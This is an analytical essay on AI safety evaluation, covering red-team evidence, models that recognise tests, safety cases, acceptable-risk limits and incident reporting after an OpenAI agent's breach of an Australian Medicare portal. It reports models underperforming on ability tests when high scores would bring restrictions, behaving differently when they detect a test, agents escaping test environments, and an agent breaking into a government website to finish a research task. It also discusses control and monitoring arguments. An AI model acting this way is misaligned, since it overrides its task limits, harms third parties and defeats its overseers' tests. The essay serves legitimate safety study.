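A failed attack can be good evidence that a model is safe, but its value depends on the testers. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a red team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If this team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. A passive benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to achieve the same effect if unsafe models fail on 0.1% of prompts and safe ones on 0.05%. But if the red team also breaks 90% of safe models, its failure is not evidence of safety. Reports usually give only the share of attacks that succeeded, which is not enough to work out how well the testers distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. Developers could estimate this by having testers attack models with planted weaknesses.

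Jones and colleagues tried to predict rare failures from small tests. Instead of recording only whether a prompt drew a harmful answer, they estimated the probability *p* that it would. They converted each probability to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

and fitted a straight line through the ten highest scores, because extreme value theory suggests that the highest score rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of prompts. By extending the line, they could estimate how dangerous the worst prompt would be in a much larger set.

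When a forecasting method used tests on 900 prompts to estimate the risk of misuse across 90,000, its estimate was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. That is useful for deciding which weaknesses to investigate, but a tenfold error is large when the harm is serious. The method was tested on models from 2024, and it assumes that real prompts come from the same source as the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt. It helps compensate for the small size of tests, but a skilled attacker can still find prompts unlike any in the sample.

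### Models that recognise tests

All of these calculations depend on a model behaving in tests as it does in use. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues write that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on ability tests when the prompt told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Training may have made careful answers more likely whenever a prompt looks like a test, which wouldn't require intentions like a person's.

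Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests but recognises 90% of them as tests and behaves unusually well in those. Only the other 1,000 are evidence about ordinary use, so the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.03% to 0.3%. If the model recognises all of them, the tests give no upper bound, and more tests of the same kind won't help.

Many models seem able to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models while they read both kinds of prompt. In each model, a simple classifier could use that activity to distinguish the two kinds much better than chance. This shows that the information is present in the model, but not that it affects the answers.

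How well models recognise a test also depends on the scenario it uses. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute asked models to distinguish records of its tests from records of real coding work. When the tests used everyday coding tasks, the models did little better than guessing. But two Claude models could pick out scenarios designed to test whether they would sabotage safety research. Tests for rare and serious misbehaviour usually need unusual scenarios of this kind.

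So far there is less evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour much. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models had compliance rates that differed by more than 1% depending on whether their outputs seemed to be observed. It cites another study in which models behaved much the same whether or not they wrote that they might be in a test. For most current models, recognition is therefore a reason to give good results less weight, but not to ignore them. The reduction should be larger for tests of deception or sabotage than for tests of medicine doses, where a model has no obvious cue to answer differently.

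Testers can make it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested by building tests from real requests, and can compare the results with a sample of monitored use. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes an audit that narrows the safety claim when the model behaves differently in tests and in use. A developer would then claim only that the model refused certain requests under test conditions.

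### A trial with beginners in a laboratory

Good scores on biology benchmarks don't show how much a chatbot helps a beginner in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured that help directly with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience.

The participants came to a laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together model how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without safety classifiers. The other 76 could use the internet but no AI tools. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in. The researchers had registered their main measure in advance,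 which was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks.

Four people with the models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759), and the ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or raised it more than two and a half times, so the result doesn't show that they made no difference.

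The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. By a standard calculation, the study would have needed about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as it had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. Of the people with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks, compared with 55.3% of those without (P = 0.059). For 21 of 22 intermediate steps, more people in the group with models reached the step. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect. This analysis is weaker evidence than the main comparison because they chose it after seeing the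 low success rates.

The trial helps explain why a benchmark can overstate a model's usefulness. The models often suggested wrong genetic sequences and reagents, errors that an expert might have noticed but a beginner might not. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video shows how to hold a pipette or what healthy cells look like.

These findings apply to beginners using models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating them as a worst-case estimate. Someone with more training, more time or a more recent model might get further. On the other hand, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain the materials themselves. Having to do so would stop many people before they began.

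Trials like this are too slow to keep up with new models. OpenAI released GPT-5 while the participants were still working, and the results appeared six months after the last session. In future trials, researchers could learn more from the same number of people by recording how far each one gets, not only whether they finish.

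## Who decides that the remaining risk is acceptable, and on what argument?

Tests may show that fewer than 0.1% of the hospital chatbot's answers are dangerous, but they can't show whether that is low enough. The size of the remaining risk is a factual question, even if nobody knows the exact answer. The decision to accept it depends on what the service is worth and who would get hurt, so people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about whether the risk is acceptable.

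In aviation and nuclear power, regulators publish limits in advance. Developers of language models mostly decide for themselves and rarely state a number.

### Numerical limits

American and European certification rules for large airliners require engineers to show that a failure which could destroy the aircraft would happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Milder failures may happen more often. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, applies the same principle in a matrix with five levels of severity and five of probability, in which some combinations are unacceptable. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) suggest a similar matrix for AI, with severity levels ranging from 10–100 deaths to humanity's complete loss of power.

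The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals set the acceptable risk from a reactor relative to risks that people already face. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death. If 5 people in 10,000 die in other accidents each year, the limit is 5 in 10 million a year.

British regulators divide risks into three zones. For members of the public, the Health and Safety Executive has treated a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. In between, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) and may leave out a safety measure only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

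Suppose a further check on the hospital's chatbot would cost £30,000 a year and prevent one death a century on average. If the hospital values preventing a death at £2 million, the check is worth £20,000 a year, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would not justify it. Under ALARP the hospital would probably have to pay for the check anyway, because a cost of one and a half times the benefit isn't grossly disproportionate, but it could refuse a check that cost £500,000 a year.

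This reasoning fails for the worst catastrophes. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that the severity of an existential catastrophe appears to be infinite, so even a negligible chance of one would outweigh everything else. They think the problem is eased by ALARP, the principle that risk should be reduced until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But no cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm, so a developer that applied ALARP literally could never stop adding safeguards and release a model. Someone still has to decide what probability of catastrophe is low enough.

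There is no agreement on what level of risk is acceptable. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a 0.1% chance of catastrophe during the period for which a system is approved. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. For a system approved for one year, these limits differ by a factor of 10,000, although the catastrophes are of roughly similar size. The stricter limit is impractical to test directly, since by the 3/n rule it would take 30 million years of use without such an event to support it.

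### Capability thresholds

By November 2025, at least 12 AI companies had published or announced a frontier safety framework, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). In these frameworks, a developer names dangerous abilities, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon. The developer sets a threshold for each ability and lists the safeguards it will add when a model crosses that threshold. Under an early Anthropic policy, for example, the company would protect a model's parameters more strongly once the model could survive and copy itself on the internet. Clymer and colleagues give an argument for this rule: a model is probably safe if it can't replicate, or if its parameters are secure and its actions are well monitored.

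Abilities are easier to test than risks, which also depend on attackers and on society's defences. That is a fair reason to use capability thresholds while the science is young, but these thresholds don't measure how much harm is likely. Bengio and colleagues found in 2026 that the frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative limits on risk, unlike the rules for aviation or nuclear power. *International AI Safety Report 2025* also notes a lack of clear methods for defining acceptable risk. Outsiders often have to infer a company's limit from what it does, such as restricting access or delaying a release.

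One framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) defines its thresholds by outcomes. The company that wrote it rates a model as critical if the model would "uniquely enable" one of the attacks the company has described, and promises to stop development if it cannot mitigate the danger. Below that level, the company weighs risks against benefits. The word "uniquely" makes the critical level hard to reach, because a model that made an attack much cheaper might not qualify if a determined attacker could carry it out without the model.

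Developers can also rewrite their frameworks, as Anthropic did in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports. A serious argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But if every company reasons this way, none will pause, and the most reckless serious competitor in effect sets the acceptable level of risk for all.

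OpenAI faced a similar decision that summer. Reuters reported on 7 August that the company could not rule out a "critical" level of cyber ability in its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra, and that it had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. Later that month, Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the critical level. Two days later it began releasing the model but limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Crossing the threshold changed how OpenAI released Astra but didn't stop it from doing so. Releasing the model may have been the right decision, but without a stated limit outsiders can't tell what level of risk would have been too high.

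### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil and the railways adopted it after their own disasters, and high-rise housing did so after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. The regulator sets a goal, and the operator must show how it has met that goal. The system is treated as unsafe until the operator has made a convincing argument.

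At the top of a safety case is a claim, for instance that a chatbot is safe enough for certain patients. Sub-claims break it into statements that people can check, and evidence supports these statements. The argument explains why the evidence is good enough. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the argument as a rule that connects what we know to what we claim.

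In the hospital's case, the evidence might be that the pharmacist found no dangerous answers among 3,000, and the sub-claim might be that fewer than 0.1% of all answers are dangerous. The argument would be that the questions were a random sample of what patients ask, and that the pharmacist recognises dangerous answers. This step is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template that attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.

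Finally, a good case includes what specialists call defeaters, which are reasons why a piece of evidence or a step in the argument might fail. For example, the pharmacist may have judged the last thousand answers in a hurry. The hospital can address this doubt by having a colleague recheck some of them. If the hospital can't answer a doubt, it should say so in the case.

### A short case for the hospital chatbot

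The hospital could claim that its chatbot, running the model version the hospital has tested, is safe enough for the next six months to answer adult patients' questions in English about medicines on their own list. Each restriction excludes something for which the hospital has no evidence. The main argument for the claim is that the hazard analysis found the important hazards, and that the system prevents each one or catches it before anyone is hurt.

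| Sub-claim | Evidence | Ground for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital has found the important hazards | Records of the STPA analysis, which nurses and patients have reviewed | Other analysts might have found different ones |
| The chatbot uses the current medication list | Logs show that the software reloads the list before every answer about a dose | A family doctor's change may take days to reach the hospital |
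| Fewer than 0.1% of answers are dangerous | A pharmacist found none among 3,000 answers to real questions | Patients may ask different questions as they get used to the service |
| The chatbot sends emergencies to urgent care | It did so in every scripted test | Staff wrote the scripts and described symptoms more clearly than a frightened patient would |
| Staff correct wrong answers in time | In drills, a pharmacist reached patients within two hours | Some patients take the tablet within minutes |

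Even if all five sub-claims are true, the hospital has to say what "safe enough" means. It could compare the chatbot with the telephone line patients use now. Lee and colleagues note that developers often have to argue by comparison, because many AI systems have no fixed standard of correctness. Buhl and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which commonly have to be at least as safe as a human driver.

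Suppose the pharmacist also checks 3,000 answers that staff gave by telephone and finds six dangerous ones. If both services were equally dangerous, the chance of all six coming from the telephone line would be 0.5^6, or 1 in 64. The chatbot is therefore probably safer per answer. But the telephone line answers 40 questions a shift and the chatbot answers 600. At a rate of 0.2%, the telephone line gives 0.08 dangerous answers a shift. The chatbot, at its upper bound of 0.1%, could give 0.6, so it could harm more people even if its error rate is lower.

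The hospital could instead use the British limits, although these were meant for hazards such as industrial plants. With one such shift a day, the chatbot gives 219,000 answers a year, of which up to 219 could be dangerous. Suppose 20,000 patients use it. If one dangerous answer in 1,000 is fatal, each patient's yearly risk of death is at most about 1 in 90,000, which is in the ALARP zone. If one in 100 is fatal, the risk could be as high as 1 in 9,000, which is intolerable.

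The tests can't show which of these figures is closer to the truth, because they don't measure how many patients follow a wrong answer or what happens to them. Follow-up calls would help measure minor injuries, but deaths are so rare that the hospital would need years of data. The hospital's managers therefore have to make a judgement, and they should say so in the safety case.

### Catastrophes and whole systems

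Clymer and colleagues restrict their safety cases to catastrophes. The developer describes the whole system and its setting, lists the outcomes it must prevent, and justifies its assumptions, for example that nobody can steal the model's parameters. It then divides the system into parts and assesses the risk from each part alone and from parts acting together.

They describe four kinds of argument that a developer can use:

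- *Inability.* The model couldn't cause the catastrophe even without restrictions.
- *Control.* The model might be able to, but safeguards such as monitoring prevent it.
- *Trustworthiness.* The model could cause the catastrophe but reliably behaves as intended.
- *Deference.* AI advisers whose judgement is at least as reliable as that of human experts consider the model safe.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on these arguments roughly in this order as models improved. For an inability argument, testers give the model safe substitutes for the dangerous task and check that it fails even after being trained on examples of how to do them. The argument is stronger if the model fails by a large margin, because users may later find ways to get more out of it.

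Astra's critical rating means OpenAI can hardly argue any more that the model is incapable of serious cyberattacks. A safety case for Astra would have to rest mainly on control, including restricted access. Arguments based on control call for caution, because agents escaped from their test environments in 2026.

Buhl and colleagues also concentrate on catastrophes but pay more attention to how the decision is made. The developer writes the case, somebody else reviews it, and senior managers or a regulator decide. The developer has to show that it followed its safety framework and also explain why a model that stays below the thresholds is safe enough, which the frameworks themselves tend to leave out.

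Habli and colleagues start from the system in use. They treat the argument about a general-purpose model as one module in the case for a whole system, such as the hospital's chatbot with its pharmacist and records. Above that case is an ethical argument that weighs safety against benefits, fairness and people's control over their own lives. This scheme suits the hospital better than the other two because most of the hospital's hazards are far less serious than a catastrophe. But the hospital can't fully assess the underlying model on its own, so it still needs evidence from the developer.

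Feakins, Habli and colleagues argue that much of the work on advanced AI treats the safety case as a justification written just before release. They say aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that test flights are only part of the evidence. This criticism fits Clymer and colleagues, who focus on deployment, better than Buhl and colleagues, who recommend starting the case during development and updating it after release. The criticism would also apply to a developer that trained a model on dangerous biology and then wrote a case based only on its filters, without explaining why it had kept that material in the training data.

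### Bias, false precision and updates

Someone who has to argue that a system is safe may stop looking for reasons why it isn't. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Feakins and colleagues cite, thinks that writing safety cases harms people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Safety engineers call the problem "paper safety". After the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, a review drew attention to the danger of safety cases becoming a bureaucratic exercise.

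Charles Haddon-Cave, who wrote the review, proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", which concentrate on how a system could fail. Clymer and colleagues propose having independent experts write a risk case alongside the developer's safety case, so that the decision-maker hears both sides, as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that Haddon-Cave meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. Their objection is a reason to be careful with the term, but it doesn't show that an opposing case would be useless. A hospital could, for example, give a second pharmacist a week to prepare the case against putting the chatbot into use.

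Numbers can also make a weak case look strong. Clymer and colleagues' scheme lets analysts assign a probability to each claim and combine the probabilities into an overall estimate. If the five sub-claims in the hospital's table are independent and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only 0.95^5, or about 77%.

Very low estimates have a further problem, because the argument behind them may be wrong. Suppose a developer calculates a yearly risk of catastrophe of 1 in 10 million, but there is a 1% chance that its reasoning contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then

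0.99 × 0.0000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001,

or 1 in 100,000, which is about 100 times the developer's figure. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possible mistake. Leaving out the numbers wouldn't remove this problem, though it would make it harder to see. It is better to state a range and say how much confidence the argument deserves. Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to use qualitative goals, and advise decision-makers not to rely on them until the methods are more robust.

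The third objection is that models change after approval. Lee and colleagues note that a supplier may update a model without telling the organisations that use it, so the system in use may no longer be the one in the safety case. Clymer and colleagues want approval to last for a limited period, with auditors who can withdraw it when new evidence undermines the case. In an example by Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for a year of improvements from better prompts and tools and must write a new case once that allowance is used up.

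The practical answer for the hospital is a contract requiring the supplier to keep the approved version running until the hospital has tested the next one. If the pharmacist needs two minutes per answer, repeating the 3,000-question test takes 100 hours, which the hospital can manage twice a year but not every fortnight.

Habli et al. and Buhl et al. both acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective. The clearest advantage of a safety case is that it shows a reviewer which assumption to challenge. A reviewer given only test results first has to guess what the developer thinks they prove.

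### Whose risk is it?

In safety engineering, a "risk owner" decides whether to accept a residual risk or spend more on reducing it. The risk owner for a language model is usually the developer, but other people bear most of the risk. Feakins and colleagues give the example of an owner who accepts more sycophancy as a side effect of training a model to refuse requests about weapons. Many people would agree with that choice, but the users whose delusions the model might encourage have no say in it.

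Habli and colleagues require the developer or operator to defend the claim that the benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed among everyone affected. The system should not entrench existing inequalities, and nobody should bear risk without getting any benefit. The woman whose former partner asks a chatbot for a threatening message is in that position, since she may never have used the service. An average over all users would barely reflect the danger to her.

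Public participation could give these people a voice. Clymer and colleagues point to the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration, in which outside experts discuss evidence and vote. Members of the public can often take part, and most of the discussion goes on the public record. Buhl and colleagues list public input as one way to choose capability thresholds.

The hospital could ask a panel of patients to choose between two settings for the chatbot. The cautious setting passes one question in five to a pharmacist, and those patients wait three hours. The other passes on one in fifty, but dangerous answers are somewhat more common. Patients can have a sensible view on this without understanding language models, as long as people who do understand them provide honest figures and explain how uncertain those figures are.

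A panel may be unrepresentative, and a majority may accept a risk that falls mainly on a few people with kidney disease. The hospital should therefore include those patients on the panel and set a maximum risk for any group, which the panel can't raise. For a general chat service with hundreds of millions of users, there is no obvious panel to ask. Elected governments could set limits for their own countries, but a catastrophe caused by a model released in one country could harm people in others.

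### The cost of waiting

Delay can also injure people. Suppose patients have 600 questions a shift and the telephone line can answer only 40, leaving 560 unanswered. If one in 2,000 unanswered questions leads to a serious injury, that is 0.28 injuries a shift. Suppose also that the chatbot gives 0.6 dangerous answers a shift, its upper bound, and that one in ten causes a serious injury, or 0.06 a shift. Delaying the chatbot by six months for more tests would then lead to about 40 more injuries than releasing it at once. But if only one in 20,000 unanswered questions leads to an injury, the same delay would prevent about six. To find out which is right, the hospital has to study what happens to patients who don't get through, as well as the chatbot.

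Nobody counts the injuries to people whom a chatbot refused to answer, so a hospital or regulator that looks only at harm from answers will tend to be too strict.

For catastrophic risks, the case for speed is weaker. Most of the benefits of a delayed model still arrive, though too late for anyone who dies in the meantime. A catastrophe that kills thousands can't be undone, and its victims may not be the people who would have benefited from an early release. Developers also earn money from releasing models, which gives them a reason to overestimate the benefits. A developer that cites lives saved as a reason for release should have to support that number with evidence as strong as a safety claim would need.

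## What has to be in place for when prevention fails?

When a safeguard fails, somebody has to notice, judge how serious the failure is, limit the damage, tell the people affected and repair what went wrong. Other developers also have to hear about it, or they may repeat the mistake. In 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and OpenAI took almost three months to tell the agency that ran it. It is unclear whether the new laws on reporting AI incidents would have required a report.

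*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) cites normal accident theory, which holds that severe accidents are inevitable over time in sufficiently complex systems. This is a general reason to prepare for failures, but the theory doesn't predict how often accidents will happen, so it can't be used to decide how much to spend on preparation. Spending nothing is hard to defend, though, because agents escaped their test environments in 2026.

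### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the public models' usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a portal with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data. It also read parts of the portal's program files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

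The early dates below come from documents tabled in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarises. All are in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
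| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The public learns of it | 97 |
| Early to mid-October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologises at a parliamentary hearing | More than 100 |
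| 10 November | The government accepts the 18 recommendations of a rapid review | 144 |

### Detection and triage

After releasing a model, a developer can run classifiers over a sample of conversations, record what agents do, follow up complaints and repeat its tests after every update. Some failures show up quickly this way, as when users noticed within days that an update had made GPT-4o flattering. Others are visible only to the deployer. If a hospital's chatbot gives a patient an outdated dose, the developer won't know unless the hospital reports it, so the hospital needs its own monitoring and a contact at the developer who will act on the report.

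Monitoring the public service would not have caught the Medicare agent, because OpenAI was using it internally. OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". People can't read that many records, so software has to select the suspicious ones. If one run in ten million contained a break-in and the software wrongly flagged one harmless run in 100,000, two billion runs would produce up to 200 real alarms and about 20,000 false ones. At five minutes each, checking them would take almost 1,700 hours. A developer can do that once, but doing it every week would require more accurate software.

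The government's systems didn't detect the breach either. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

Earlier detection might also have helped people outside Australia. Twenty-two days after the Medicare breach, other OpenAI agents began their attack on Hugging Face. If someone had noticed in June that an agent would break into a website to finish a research task, OpenAI would have had a reason to check its other agents. Nobody can know whether that would have prevented the attack.

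Triage means deciding how serious an incident is and who has to know about it. The Medicare breach did little damage, since the portal held general statistics. But it may have been the first time an AI agent hacked a government website, and developers can learn from near misses like this before serious harm occurs. Yet OpenAI reported it as a "security vulnerability", to an email address meant for tip-offs from the public. The email arrived at 2.42 on a Thursday morning and went unread for almost 36 hours. Staff began to validate it after the weekend. That pace may be tolerable for an ordinary software flaw, but an AI company reporting a break-in by its own agent should have been able to contact somebody senior directly.

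### Containment and notice

The quickest way to contain an incident is usually to stop the agent, withdraw its passwords or restore the previous version of a model. None of these steps works for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. In the Medicare case, they would also have come too late, since the agent's run was long over. But the hole in the portal remained, and anyone else could have used it without a password. The delay mattered mainly because the only people who could close the hole did not hear of it for 83 days, although OpenAI knew about it for the last 29. Services Australia has since switched the portal off for good and is moving its public data to another government site, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Albanian news site 24-ore in *Australia forcon mbikëqyrjen e inteligjencës artificiale pas shkeljes së faqes qeveritare*.

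An operator can notify the people affected only if it knows who they are. A chat service can email its account holders, but it usually has no way to reach someone who was harmed without using it, such as the woman whose former partner asked it for a threatening message. The service could at least give such people a contact form that doesn't require an account.

### Repair and lessons

Kwon told the parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had responded with extra monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model goes online in a way it shouldn't. He also supported mandatory reporting of similar incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The monitoring addresses the right weakness, but it helps only if it detects a break-in while the agent is still active.

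Other developers can learn less from the case than they should. The government published the review's recommendations but not its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), so developers can read what Australia may require of them but not what the review found had gone wrong. The government has good reason to withhold details that might help another attacker. It could still share a fuller version of the findings confidentially with other developers and publish whatever is safe to release, as air accident investigators do when they explain a crash to the whole industry.

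Casper and Mindermann list shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents among their research priorities. They also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. If so, better incident reports would mainly help by showing developers which known precautions they are neglecting.

### What developers have to report

The EU, California and New York have each made it compulsory to report some incidents, and the table compares their rules. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but it gives developers of the most capable general-purpose models a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI has signed the code.

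| Rules | What counts as an incident | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | The model's provider, to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
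| EU code of practice | The same harms, with a separate deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | Companies that signed it, to the same bodies | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The same harms | The system's provider, to the market surveillance authority of the country concerned | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 for other cases |
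| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control of a model or from theft of or tampering with its parameters; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this clearly raises catastrophic risk | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if somebody's life is in imminent danger |
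| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Much the same as in California, after amendments in early 2026 | Developers of frontier models, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

The duties for high-risk systems will have practical effect only when the postponed rules for them apply, in December 2027 at the earliest. California counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. The American laws therefore don't cover an ordinary dosing error, even if it kills a patient.

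The Medicare breach would probably have fallen outside them too. It injured nobody, and the agent got past the portal's defences, which is different from deceiving OpenAI. The closest match is the European code's category of cybersecurity breaches, but reading some statistics files may not count as serious, and the portal wasn't in Europe.

If the breach had counted under these rules, their deadlines would have helped. The clock starts when the developer learns of an incident, which here was 12 August. New York's rule would have required a report by 15 August, the European code by 17 August and California's rule by 27 August. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia two weeks after the last of these dates. But the report would have gone to an office in Albany, Brussels or Sacramento, and the rules would not have required OpenAI to warn the agency whose website had the flaw. The deadlines also would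 not have covered the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach. A rule that starts the clock at discovery slightly favours companies that look less carefully for incidents, so it should come with a duty to monitor.

Australia plans to go further by making companies report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, Albanese said on 10 November. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* describes the duty as immediate. The recommendation is only that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no new duty and sets no start date. Legislation is due in 2027.

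Companies that report promptly may get some protection from penalties, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an article copied on the news aggregator HeadTopics. In American aviation, pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes have been able to avoid some penalties since the 1970s. A similar arrangement makes sense for AI because the developer is often the only one who knows what happened. The protection should cover the prompt report of an honest mistake, but not any negligence that may have caused it.

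A broad definition of an incident has drawbacks too, because a very large service might have a thousand failures a day and no regulator could read a separate report on each. Regulators could ask for individual reports on serious or novel incidents and monthly totals for the rest.

### What organisations do after an incident

Most of what researchers know about responses to AI incidents comes from the press. In *When AI Fails, What Works?* (March 2026), Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues combined three public databases to get 9,705 news articles. They used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to list the responses each article reported. It found at least one in 6,893 articles, or 71%. In one article about disturbing videos on YouTube's app for children, it found nine, including an apology, the removal of more than 50 channels and an age limit on some videos.

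The researchers compared these actions with an existing classification in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*. It sorts 831 measures recommended in 13 frameworks and similar documents into 23 types. Testing and auditing appeared 127 times in those documents and risk management 125 times, but monitoring after deployment appeared only 50 times.

Popchanovska and colleagues needed nine further types to cover what organisations had done in practice. Seven of them form four new categories:

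- withdrawing or restricting a product
- lawsuits, police action and regulation
- financial remedies and exclusion from markets
- denying responsibility or harm

The other two are investigations after the incident, and training or support for the people affected. The nine new types accounted for 9,629 of the 23,994 labels that the model assigned, or 40%. The frameworks seem to cover prevention at length but include rather little about what organisations do after an incident. Popchanovska and colleagues report a 67% increase in coverage, but that figure is the number of labels for new types divided by the number for old ones, and the number of types rose by 39%.

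Despite the title, the study doesn't show which responses work, since it didn't follow up on whether the harm stopped. It also counts denial as a form of mitigation, although denial protects the company and does nothing for anyone who was hurt. And because it counts articles, an incident covered by fifty newspapers could count fifty times as much as one covered by a single local paper. The researchers checked 300 classified texts by hand and found that different prompts changed the shares by only 1% to 3%. That shows the model was consistent, but not necessarily accurate.

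In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues counted incidents instead. They had GPT-4 Turbo classify what followed each of 1,060 incidents submitted to one of the same databases before December 2024.

| Response | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| A statement by those responsible, such as an apology or explanation | 51% |
| Any remedy | 25% |
| Any reform | 20% |
| A change in law or policy | 7% |
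| Compensation | 6% |
| Withdrawal of a product or feature | 4% |

Talk is thus about twice as common as any remedy. This broad pattern is probably right, but the small percentages are unreliable. The model agreed with human coders on 87% of actions in a test sample. If it wrongly recorded a withdrawal in only 3% of the incidents that had none, about 31 of the roughly 42 withdrawals it recorded would be errors. Companies also make changes without announcing them, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge, so the real share of incidents with some remedy may be higher.

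### What press reports miss

The AI Incident Database is another of the three sources in the March study. According to *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the database had collected more than 1,200 incidents by 2025, 279 of them since the start of that year. The rise could mean that AI is causing more harm, that more people use it, or that more journalists write about it. The database can't show which explanation is right, because it doesn't record how often people use AI without incident.

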